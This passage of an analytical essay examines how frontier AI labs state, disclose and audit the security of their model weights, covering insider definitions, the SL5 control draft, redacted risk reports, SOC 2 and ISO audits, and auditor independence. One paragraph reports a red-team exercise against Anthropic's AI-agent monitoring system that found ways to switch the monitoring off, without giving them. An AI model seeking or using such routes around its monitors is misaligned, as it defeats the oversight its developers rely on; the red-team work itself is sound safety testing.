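Habryka's reading fits the text better. The footnote that defines insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the May change by citing the small number of *employees* who could steal the weights. Karnofsky's category makes sense for security, because people with authorised access are hard to defend against no matter who employs them, but few readers would infer it from the policy. This doesn't show that Anthropic breached the policy. Under Karnofsky's definition, Anthropic promised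 to stop attacks by cloud staff without authorised access. He said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but that he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

Karnofsky concluded that a policy probably shouldn't be so detailed, because nobody can be sure in advance which measures will matter most. This is a serious objection to precise claims in general, since a lab that commits to details may spend money on the wrong defences or quietly reinterpret its words. But giving the claim an end date deals with much of this problem, because the lab can openly replace it once it is outdated. The trouble here also came from a missing definition rather than too much detail. Habryka suggested explicitly exempting the large cloud companies, which would have taken one sentence.

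The meaning of ASL-3 still matters because, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

### Turning a level into a list of controls

A lab can also make a claim more definite by listing the measures behind it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from frontier labs, is drawing up such a list for the highest of RAND's security levels. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sets out 43 controls in ten families, such as physical protection, personnel security and supply chains.

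Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay, or set of additions, to a US government catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One requires "a diverse set of information technologies" for components that the organisation chooses. They fill the blank with the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and require at least two in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the link. An inspector can check this by looking at the equipment. A lab that already follows the catalogue can also see at once what SL5 adds.

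The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends building on a proven baseline until there is a dedicated standard for AI data centres. NIST has since published draft guidance for these centres, which may be included in federal contracts, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

The SL5 draft starts with the measures that take longest. Chip companies have to design security features into a processor before they manufacture it, and a lab can't quickly turn an ordinary office into a building that blocks radio signals and eavesdropping. Vetting staff and setting up a programme to detect insiders also take time. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. A lab that leaves the slow measures until the need is urgent won't be able to meet that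 six-month target.

A list like this could have prevented much of the argument about insiders. Thiergart and colleagues sort people into five levels by what they can access. In their draft, only people at the top level may enter without an escort the areas that hold protected models, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, explicitly including vendors, needs an escort from the top level, so a cloud company's technician would have to follow the same rule as the lab's own engineers.

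### Why meeting every control doesn't prove the level

As with RAND's benchmarks, a lab could meet every control in the draft and still have its weights stolen. Nobody has tested the 43 controls against a top-priority operation by a major state, and the draft is deliberately incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security government standards, and that later versions will add them.

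Some of the controls leave the hardest decision to the lab. One requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the area where the weights are, so that stealing them would take unacceptably long. The draft doesn't specify the limit or how long counts as unacceptable. A lab that chose a month and a lab that chose ten years could both report meeting the control.

A lab could also meet every requirement of a control and still fail to stop an attacker. The draft requires labs to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks, such as poisoned training data. But Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and SL5 is meant to protect against the most sophisticated adversaries. They have similar doubts about staff vetting, because private companies can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can.

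Measures that work separately can fail in combination. The draft requires AI chips to run only code that the lab has approved, but an attacker who controls the rest of the computer might arrange approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also ask labs to prevent such sequences, but they list as an open question whether this is feasible for ordinary work such as training.

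Under the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether its buildings meet the controls. For rooms that hold secret intelligence, a government agency would normally decide. When a lab certifies its own buildings, outsiders have little more than the lab's word. Thiergart and colleagues list as another open question whether this kind of self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

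## Publishing evidence without helping attackers

A lab can back up its security claims by publishing facts about its defences. Spies and criminals will read them too, but many of the facts a customer or regulator most needs are of little use to a thief.

### Sorting the details

Before publishing a detail, a lab can compare what an honest reader would learn from it with what a thief who had already studied the lab for months would gain.

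| Detail | What an honest reader learns | What a thief gains | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attackers the claim covers and excludes | What the claim means | Almost nothing | In public |
| Kinds of control, such as two-person approval | Whether an obvious measure is missing | Little, since most large companies use similar ones | In public |
| Who checked the defences, and what they were allowed to see | Whether anyone independent has looked | A few names to target | In public |
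| Flaws the lab has found and fixed | Whether it looks for its own mistakes | Little, if the fix reached every machine | In public, after the fix |
| How many machines or people each control covers | How much the list of controls is worth | A reason to look for the exceptions | In public as a rough figure, in full to a regulator |
| Flaws still open | How weak the lab is today | A way in | In confidence |
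| Settings that trigger an alarm | Whether monitoring would catch a theft | How slowly to copy the file | In confidence |

The hardest decision is how much to publish about coverage, meaning which machines each control applies to. A lab that says "we require two people to approve access" could mean every machine that holds weights or only one, so a list of controls without coverage figures is weak evidence. A lab can often publish a limit without revealing the setting behind it. For example, it could state that copying the whole weight file at the fastest speed its network allows would take at least three months, and keep secret how much traffic sets off an alarm.

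A lab can also safely describe weaknesses it has already patched. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has patched some of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal security blog. Anthropic described other weaknesses, including simple ways to switch the monitoring off, only in an unredacted version of its report, partly to keep them out of future AI models' training data.

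### Does secrecy protect a defence or hide a weak one?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key should need to be secret, because its users can replace it quickly. Security engineers have since extended this principle to other systems. Applied to AI labs, it suggests the objection that publishing the design of good defences should do no harm, so a lab that refuses is probably hiding weaknesses.

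The objection is right about much of a lab's security. Encryption, physical login keys and two-person approval all work even when the thief knows about them, so a lab that won't confirm it uses them deserves suspicion. The objection doesn't hold for alarm settings or unfixed flaws. An alarm setting is like a cryptographic key because the lab can change it easily and a thief who learns it can stay just below the level that triggers the alarm. Unfixed flaws aren't part of the design, so Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a company to disclose them.

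Hidden defences also become less effective the more often people attack them. The legal scholar Peter Swire made this point in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Hackers can probe a widely used firewall repeatedly and share what they learn, so they soon discover its hidden features. An army crossing a minefield has few chances to learn where the mines are. Weight theft is somewhere in between. A lab can closely watch the few machines that store its weights, but an intelligence agency can probe the surrounding systems for years.

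Secrecy also helps least against the attackers who matter most. Anthropic (2026) publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of its safety goals, and redacts parts of it to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. But all its full-time employees receive the unredacted version, so a state that has recruited one of them can presumably read it. The redactions therefore mostly keep information from criminals and rivals who have no source inside the company. An outsider can reasonably ask any lab whether its security claim would still hold against an attacker who had the unredacted documents. The lab can answer yes or no in public without revealing their contents.

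### Ten controls and six hidden caveats

Anthropic has published some details about how it secures its model weights. Its policy now requires regular reports on catastrophic risk, and the first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. It names six kinds of attack that the company considered: hijacking employee devices, tampering with supplies, physical attacks, breaking into cloud systems, users gaining powers they shouldn't have, and copying data out. It also lists ten "notable" controls.

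Five of these make a stolen login less useful. Staff need a physical security key and an Anthropic-approved device. A second employee must approve requests for the weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. The other five are a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, barriers between parts of the network, rules against storing weights outside approved cloud locations, limits on how fast data can leave, and central monitoring for unusual activity.

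Some of these claims are easier to believe than others. Every employee would know if the company didn't require security keys, so a false statement would be hard to keep up. But few people know how tight the limit on outgoing data is. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary, and the February report describes them only as making theft "more time-consuming and detectable", with no figure for how long it would take. A reader can't tell whether the limits have become stricter.

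None of the ten directly addresses a physical attack on a data centre, although physical attacks are one of the six categories. The list is incomplete, so Anthropic may still have such protection. But in October Anthropic added data-centre physical security to its goals for July 2027 because it is building more data centres of its own, so the work is unfinished.

The February report also doesn't settle the dispute over insiders. One passage excludes "sophisticated insiders" and people with *persistent* access to systems that process weights, which seems to promise protection against an engineer who could ask for access but doesn't have it. But a later footnote repeats the 2025 definition, which excludes that engineer too. The report could have resolved this conflict without helping attackers.

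In the February report, Anthropic marked one redaction among the controls, in the note on two-person approval. It also removed an entire appendix, including the title, citing "public safety considerations". The second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, also has a section on model weight security. It lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

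That leaves an outsider with little to rely on. Stopping a particular attack usually takes more than one control. If a reader doesn't know which four of the ten controls are free of caveats, the chance that any two given controls are both free of them is 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13 per cent. For three controls it is about 3 per cent. The caveats might be trivial, such as one old system awaiting replacement, or they might exempt half the staff. The increase from one marked redaction to six doesn't necessarily mean that security got worse, since Anthropic may have described its exceptions more fully the second time.

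Anthropic has a good reason not to name the six controls, because naming them would show a thief where to start. It could still say how serious the caveats are. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of recommendations to governments published in June, proposes a suitable standard. Companies should redact only what they must and note the nature of each redaction. Readers of the public version should also be able to reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all the company's information. An appendix without a title meets this last requirement only if its contents don't affect that conclusion, which a public reader can't check.

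Someone who has seen the full text can judge whether the redactions are justified. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic showed METR the redacted passages and asked whether removing them was appropriate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can now request an outside review of any risk report, but it did not request one for the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

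### An admission against interest

The February report keeps the 2025 policy's exclusions, including sophisticated insiders and states that target Anthropic. Anthropic writes that stopping such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* repeats that the company doesn't meet this higher bar and adds that no other frontier developer does either.

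Anthropic's admission about its own security is strong evidence that it could not stop a determined state. Suppose a reader initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that it could. Suppose also that a lab that could stop such an attacker would publish this admission 1 per cent of the time, and a lab that could not would publish it 20 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/20, so the reader's estimate should fall from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. The exact figures hardly matter, because a company has little reason to understate its security to customers and investors.

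Excluding foreign states from its promise may make the rest of Anthropic's document more believable, but it is weak evidence that the ten controls would stop the attackers Anthropic does claim to stop, such as criminal gangs. A lab that criminals could easily rob would have even more reason to exclude foreign states.

The statement about other labs isn't an admission, because it makes Anthropic look no worse than its competitors. Anthropic also can't inspect their defences. The statement is probably true, but there are better reasons to believe it than Anthropic's word: RAND thought in 2024 that the highest level of security was out of reach, and press reports have put OpenAI at about the same level as Anthropic.

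Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's SL4 before AI systems can do the work of large teams of top researchers, though Anthropic won't commit to this alone. Anthropic thinks such systems are plausible as soon as early 2027. Its main programme of security improvements has a target date of July 2027, by which it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the items on the list. A reader who compares these statements with the admission can infer that, by Anthropic's own account, a model that calls for SL4 could arrive before the company has finished the programme, which it doesn't describe as reaching SL4.

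Mowshowitz says it is unacceptable to leave states out of scope now that Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than anything it sells. The August report still slightly improved his opinion of the company. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones it described, but hadn't expected to hear about all of them. His improved opinion depends mostly on his assumption that Anthropic isn't "silently omitting the worst of it", and he points out that a review of the report by Anthropic's own model, Claude, suggests that at least one item was redacted in full.

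### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 developers' policies covered the security of model weights, more than the nine that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Weight security is therefore a standard topic, but the companies say quite different things about it.

The 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a security level from RAND's scale for each dangerous capability: SL2 for most kinds of misuse, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These targets are clearer than Anthropic's "highly protected against most attackers". But they are recommendations for when a model reaches the capability threshold, and they don't show which level Google has reached today.

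OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, also from 2025, requires stronger security once a model's capabilities reach a threshold called "High". It describes that security mainly through general principles that would fit almost any well-run technology company, such as giving staff only the access they need and having several layers of defence. Its most useful commitment is to have outsiders audit the controls and to publish a summary of the findings, because a reader can ask to see the latest summary.

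Of the three, Anthropic states most clearly what its present security is *not* meant to stop, though this doesn't make it the most secure. Publishing such exclusions exposes a lab to criticism that another lab, with the same defences or worse ones, can avoid by publishing only principles.

### What the law makes labs disclose

Three laws now require large developers to describe their security, with different readers and very different penalties.

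| Law | What it asks about weight security | Who sees the answer | Maximum fine for a false statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework describing how the lab stops insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring *unreleased* weights | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, after amendments that brought it close to California's law | The public, with redactions, and a state oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
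| EU AI Act and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The attackers the lab's security is meant to stop, and the measures against them | The EU's AI Office in detail; the public may get a summary | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law sets no minimum standard of security, so a lab with weak defences could comply by describing them accurately. A lab may redact details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, among other reasons, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a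 materially false or misleading statement, unless the lab made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The maximum fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

The law's focus on unreleased weights is sensible, because a lab's most valuable model may be one the public doesn't know exists. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. But released models are also worth stealing, and a lab can satisfy the law's wording without describing how it protects those on its cloud partners' machines.

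The European rules are more useful here because they can give the regulator a security claim that somebody could test. The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, explains what that means. A signatory must set a "security goal" that names the kinds of attacker it means to stop, including insiders. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, can also demand more information and seek a much larger fine if the company misleads it. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

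The existence of a safety and security framework is hardly evidence of good security, because a lab with weak security could write one in a few weeks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording, drawn mainly from the European code, with blanks for a developer to fill in. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with the code and doesn't consider it state of the art. A specific statement in a framework counts for more only if the lab risks a serious penalty for lying.

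Anthropic wants US federal law to go further. Its June proposals would require labs to describe their security in general terms to the public, give a government agency detailed documents on request, and certify every year that they had followed their own framework. Fines for breaches such as failing to report an incident would rise with the company's worldwide revenue. The agency could read the six caveats that the public can't. GovAI complained that Anthropic's risk reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". The same would be true of these documents unless the agency also inspected the systems.

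### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers can sometimes learn as much from a seller's silence as from an announcement. Suppose each lab's security has a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and a lab can prove its score at no cost. If no lab publishes, customers assume the average, 50, so every lab above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then realise that the silent labs are all below 50 and assume 25, so the labs above 25 publish too. This continues until every lab scoring above 0 has a reason to publish, and customers can assume that any silent lab scores 0.

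The argument assumes that publishing does a lab no harm. Suppose instead that publishing helps attackers, and that the harm to the lab is equivalent to losing 20 points. A lab will now publish only if its score minus 20 is higher than the score customers assume for silent labs. The cut-off is 40, since 40 − 20 is 20, the average score of the labs below 40. Silence still lowers customers' estimate of a lab, but by less than it would if publishing were harmless. If the harm is equivalent to losing 50 points, even a lab with a perfect score gains nothing by publishing, and customers can learn nothing from silence.

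The labs with the best security may also have the most to hide. Suppose publishing is free again, but the top fifth of labs, those scoring above 80, have to stay silent. Weaker labs can hide among them, so only labs scoring between about 43 and 80 publish. Almost a third of the silent labs are from the top fifth, and the rest score below about 43.

A reader should judge a lab's silence by what the lab is withholding. A lab can say which attackers its security promise covers, whether an outsider has checked the defences, and whether they would hold if the design leaked, all with almost no loss of security. If it won't answer these questions, it has probably decided that the answers would look bad. But both careful and careless labs would refuse to publish alarm settings or unfixed flaws, so a reader can't use that refusal to tell them apart.

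Some labs may be silent because they don't know the answer. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers know the quality of their own goods, but a lab with poor records may not know how many copies of its weights exist or which machines a security control doesn't cover. Outsiders can't tell this ignorance from deliberate secrecy. The ignorance also weakens security, because a lab that can't list the copies of its weights can't protect all of them.

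## Audits and certificates

A lab can show an auditor details it can't safely publish, such as alarm settings and unfixed flaws, and the auditor can then publish a conclusion. Outsiders then don't have to take the lab's word for everything, but they need to know what question the auditor answered. The audits most labs already have are mainly meant to reassure business customers that their data is safe, which is a different question from whether an intelligence agency could steal the model weights.

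### A SOC 2 examination from start to finish

Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, short for System and Organization Controls. An accounting firm writes it under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a Type 1 examination, the auditor judges whether a company's controls, as they stood on a single day, were well designed. In a Type 2, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months. Suppose the imaginary lab that makes Model M orders a Type 2.

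The lab itself decides which system the auditor will examine and writes a description of the software, machines, staff and data involved. The audit must cover security, and the lab chooses whether it also covers availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether the system processes data correctly. The lab could include the service that answers customers' questions and leave out the machines on which it trains its next model, in which case the auditor would not examine what may be the lab's most valuable weights.

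Next the lab lists its controls and explains how they meet the AICPA's broad criteria. One requires a company to restrict access to information well enough to meet its own objectives, which come largely from its promises to customers. If the lab has promised to keep customers' data private but has promised nothing about its weights, it may pass without any test aimed at weight theft.

The lab and the auditor then agree on a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor interviews staff, watches them work, inspects records and repeats some procedures. For tasks staff do often, such as approving access, the auditor checks a sample, commonly about 25 cases.

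An auditor who checks a sample of access requests has a good chance of catching frequent lapses but will probably miss a single theft. Suppose the lab's staff made 2,000 requests for access to the weights during the period, and the auditor checks 25 of them at random. If 5 per cent of the requests went through without a second person's approval, the auditor has about a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.95²⁵). If one request came from a thief, the chance that the sample includes it is 1.25 per cent (25/2,000).

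The auditor lists each test and its result, including exceptions (cases where a control didn't work). An exception doesn't necessarily prevent a clean opinion, because the auditor may decide that other controls made up for it. In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the lab's description is fair and that its controls were well designed and worked throughout the period, giving "reasonable assurance" that the lab met its commitments. If there is a serious problem, the auditor can qualify the opinion, give an adverse one, or decline to give one. A SOC 2 report gives an opinion rather than a score or a certification, although companies often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

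The lab can also leave its suppliers' controls out of the examination, which accountants call the carve-out method. The lab then lists what it assumes its cloud host does, and the auditor doesn't test those assumptions. In the imaginary lab's assurance case, the weakest step was the claim about the cloud host's staff. A carve-out report would contain no tests of that claim, so the reader would need the host's own report.

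Customers usually see the full document only after signing a confidentiality agreement. The public may get a shorter version, a SOC 3, without the list of tests and exceptions.

### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. A company chooses the scope, assesses its own risks, decides which ones it will accept, and selects controls for the rest. It must compare its selection with a list of 93 controls and justify any it leaves out. An outside certification body reviews the documents, then visits to check that staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Outsiders can usually see the certificate, which is about a page long, but not the auditor's findings or the list of controls the company left out.

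ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It has 38 controls of its own and requires companies to assess how their AI systems affect people, keep track of their data, and assign responsibility for decisions. A lab that meets the standard probably has some order in its internal decisions, but very little of the standard deals with theft.

| | What a clean result means | What it leaves out when the attacker is a state |
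|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The controls the lab listed worked in the cases tested, well enough to meet its commitments | There is no stated attacker, nobody has to attempt a break-in, and the cloud host's staff are often out of scope |
| ISO 27001 | The lab has a working process for finding and handling security risks | The lab may decide in writing to accept the risk of theft by a state |
| ISO 42001 | The lab has a working process for managing its AI systems and their effects | Nearly everything about theft |

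Anthropic lists all three among its credentials, yet it concedes that it couldn't stop theft by a determined state. A lab can therefore hold all three and still be vulnerable to such theft.

As with RAND's benchmarks, a failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. Suppose 95 per cent of the labs that could stop a criminal gang have a clean SOC 2, and so do 80 per cent of the labs that couldn't. Someone who gives a lab a 50 per cent chance of being able to stop the gang should raise that to only 54 per cent on seeing a clean SOC 2, but lower it to 20 per cent on learning that the lab can't get one. The percentages are invented, but a failure will be the stronger evidence for any certificate that most weak labs can also get.

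### Certificates that attract worse firms

A certificate can be worse than useless if weak firms want it more than strong ones do. Benjamin Edelman tested for this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), a study of the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors.

Edelman took a list of about half a million popular websites from a large American internet provider and noted which ones held a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer. For an independent measure of each site's behaviour, he used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software visited sites automatically, downloaded their programs to check for spyware, and signed up at each one with a different email address to see which led to spam.

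Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the sites without one. The odds that a site was trustworthy were therefore about 17.5 to 1 with the seal and 39 to 1 without it. Because so few sites had the seal, the odds for all sites were also roughly 39 to 1. This gives the seal a likelihood ratio of 17.5/39, or about 0.45, which means that visitors who saw it should have trusted the site less.

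Edelman still found the difference when he compared complicated commercial sites only with each other, to allow for the possibility that such sites are more likely both to buy seals and to misbehave. He attributed it to weak checks, since TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' own reports and rarely withdrew a seal. A competing programme, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its members were slightly more trustworthy than other sites. Later evidence fits his account of the checks. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013.

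The study is an imperfect test of TRUSTe's certification, because a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe certified that sites followed their own privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware. But visitors who took the seal to mean that a site was safe were still wrong about the sites that failed.

Edelman's result probably doesn't carry over to SOC 2 at frontier labs. A SOC 2 takes far more effort to get than the seals did, and when nearly every large lab has one, labs with weak security can't use it to stand out. I would worry more about any new "AI security" certificate that several issuers compete to sell, because labs with poor defences would have the most reason to look for the easiest issuer.

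### The allegations against Delve

Even a strict standard is worth little if nobody checks that companies meet it. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI to get companies through compliance work in days rather than weeks or months. By January 2026 it had more than 1,000 customers, one of its founders told Inc., a business magazine.

In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former Delve customers, accused the company in *Delve* of inventing evidence of board meetings, tests and procedures that had never taken place. The group also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the audit firms signed whatever they received. Those firms appeared to be American, but the group said they were Indian "certification mills" with shell companies in the United States.

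The main evidence was a set of leaked documents. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, and the blog Cyber Matters said they shared the same grammatical errors. Delve denied generating reports, according to another blog, Development Corporate.

Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Accountants use templates, so a good deal of repeated text is normal. Cyber Matters emphasizes that all 259 Type 2 reports in the leak listed no security incidents, which is unlikely but possible. A SOC 2 has to mention only serious incidents, and most of Delve's customers were probably small. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident during the period, the chance that all 259 had none would be about 7 per cent. The most damaging allegation is that auditors' conclusions were written before clients had described their companies, which, if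 true, means the auditors cannot have examined the companies before reaching those conclusions.

Many of the customers may not have known, but IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may still be legally liable. Frontier labs face the same problem through their suppliers. A lab that lets a small software firm into its network because the firm has a SOC 2 report is trusting an auditor it has probably never heard of. The lab can at least check whether the audit firm is licensed and has passed the review by another accounting firm that the AICPA's programme requires every three years.

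### How much deception an auditor could detect

SOC 2 auditors assume that the company is mostly honest with them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new kind of audit in which that assumption can vary. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how sure an auditor can be of a conclusion.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Deception the auditor could detect | Rough cost |
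|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system, through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | Almost none, since the auditor largely accepts what the company states | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months at least | Sample logs, decision records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
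| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring or several parties collude | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Nearly all, apart from methods that even well-funded experts haven't thought of | Several million dollars a year |

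Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates.

The levels are easiest to understand with a specific claim, such as the imaginary lab's sub-claim that no employee can copy the weights without a second person's help.

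At AAL-1, the auditor would read the approval policy and ask the head of security whether staff follow it. Auditors at this level mostly get access to the model itself, which lets them test whether it will help someone build a weapon but not check who can open the server room. An AAL-1 audit is therefore very weak evidence that the weights are safe from theft.

An AAL-2 auditor would sample approval records and trace them back to the people involved. Interviews with engineers would matter as much, because engineers know what happens when a server fails overnight and no one is available to approve anything. But the auditor would still have to assume that the samples were typical and that nobody had built a hidden way around the system.

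An AAL-3 auditor could choose any machine and search it for copies of the weights that aren't on the lab's list. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume the lab might have forged the logs, and would need evidence from the hardware that the lab couldn't fake. Brundage and colleagues have arms-control treaties in mind here, such as a US-China agreement on AI safety that each side would want to verify.

An assurance level such as AAL-4 measures how hard it would be for the lab to fool the auditor, while a security level such as SL4 measures how hard it would be for a thief to steal from the lab. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a lab is only at SL2. A press release that mentions an "AAL-3 audit" without the auditor's conclusion therefore leaves out the important part, which is how secure the auditor found the lab to be.

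Deep access also makes the auditor a new insider, whom a foreign agency could bribe. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and splitting sensitive material among several people. The risk is smaller in a security audit, because someone checking how a lab guards its weights rarely needs access to the weights themselves.

An audit's conclusion, like a security claim, goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. They suggest a full security examination once or twice a year, with extra reviews after major events.

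### Why some inspections work better than others

For RAND, Mitch and colleagues studied American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. All of the regimes began from a belief that the market alone would not produce enough security. They identified four things a regime needs: an organisation with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and gaps were more common.

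The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies the kind of armed attacker that a nuclear power plant must be able to defeat. Its inspectors oversee a mock assault on each plant at least once every three years. If the attackers expose a serious weakness, the plant must add protection before the inspectors leave. No certificate for AI labs combines a specified attacker, a realistic test and an immediate consequence for failure.

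The cybersecurity agency CISA used to inspect high-risk chemical sites to make sure terrorists couldn't steal or blow up their stocks. More than a third of its inspections found at least one security gap. In July 2023, Congress let the underlying law expire. CISA's inspectors were as competent as before, but the agency could no longer require sites to admit them or fix what they found.

In health care, the audits were too narrow. Federal rules on medical privacy contain 180 requirements that a government audit programme could test. In 2024, the health department's inspector general found that the programme had assessed only eight of them. None of the eight concerned physical or technical safeguards, so a hospital could have passed an audit without working locks or encryption.

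The study's options for AI differ in the same way. Under binding government standards, a regulator could suspend operations at a lab that doesn't comply. Under certification by an industry body, the heaviest penalty would be losing the certificate, and a lab that expected to fail could leave the scheme. A clean result under the government standards would therefore be much stronger evidence for an outsider, even if the two checklists were identical.

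### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

A company that orders a SOC 2 audit usually picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year, so the auditor has a reason not to be too strict.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues measured how inaccurate audits can be when companies hire their own auditors. Their experiment covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required the plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements arranged by the researchers showed that 59 per cent did.

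For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can separate the effect of the payment from that of the repeat checks. Repeat checks would also be harder at AI labs, because no instrument measures the risk of theft. But a second auditor could re-examine the same 25 access requests and compare results.

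Brundage and colleagues say auditors' pay should never depend on their findings, but think this isn't enough because auditors may still fear losing future work or access. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the lab, require waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms, and develop alternatives to payment by the lab. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to independence. There are so few frontier labs that a specialist audit firm might find it hard to keep each client below that share.

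A large general firm depends less on any one client, but it may have other conflicts of interest. Accenture, a consulting company, now evaluates Anthropic's models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that frightened those businesses could cost it sales. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

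### Outside review under Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to commission an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The redactions count as heavy if someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

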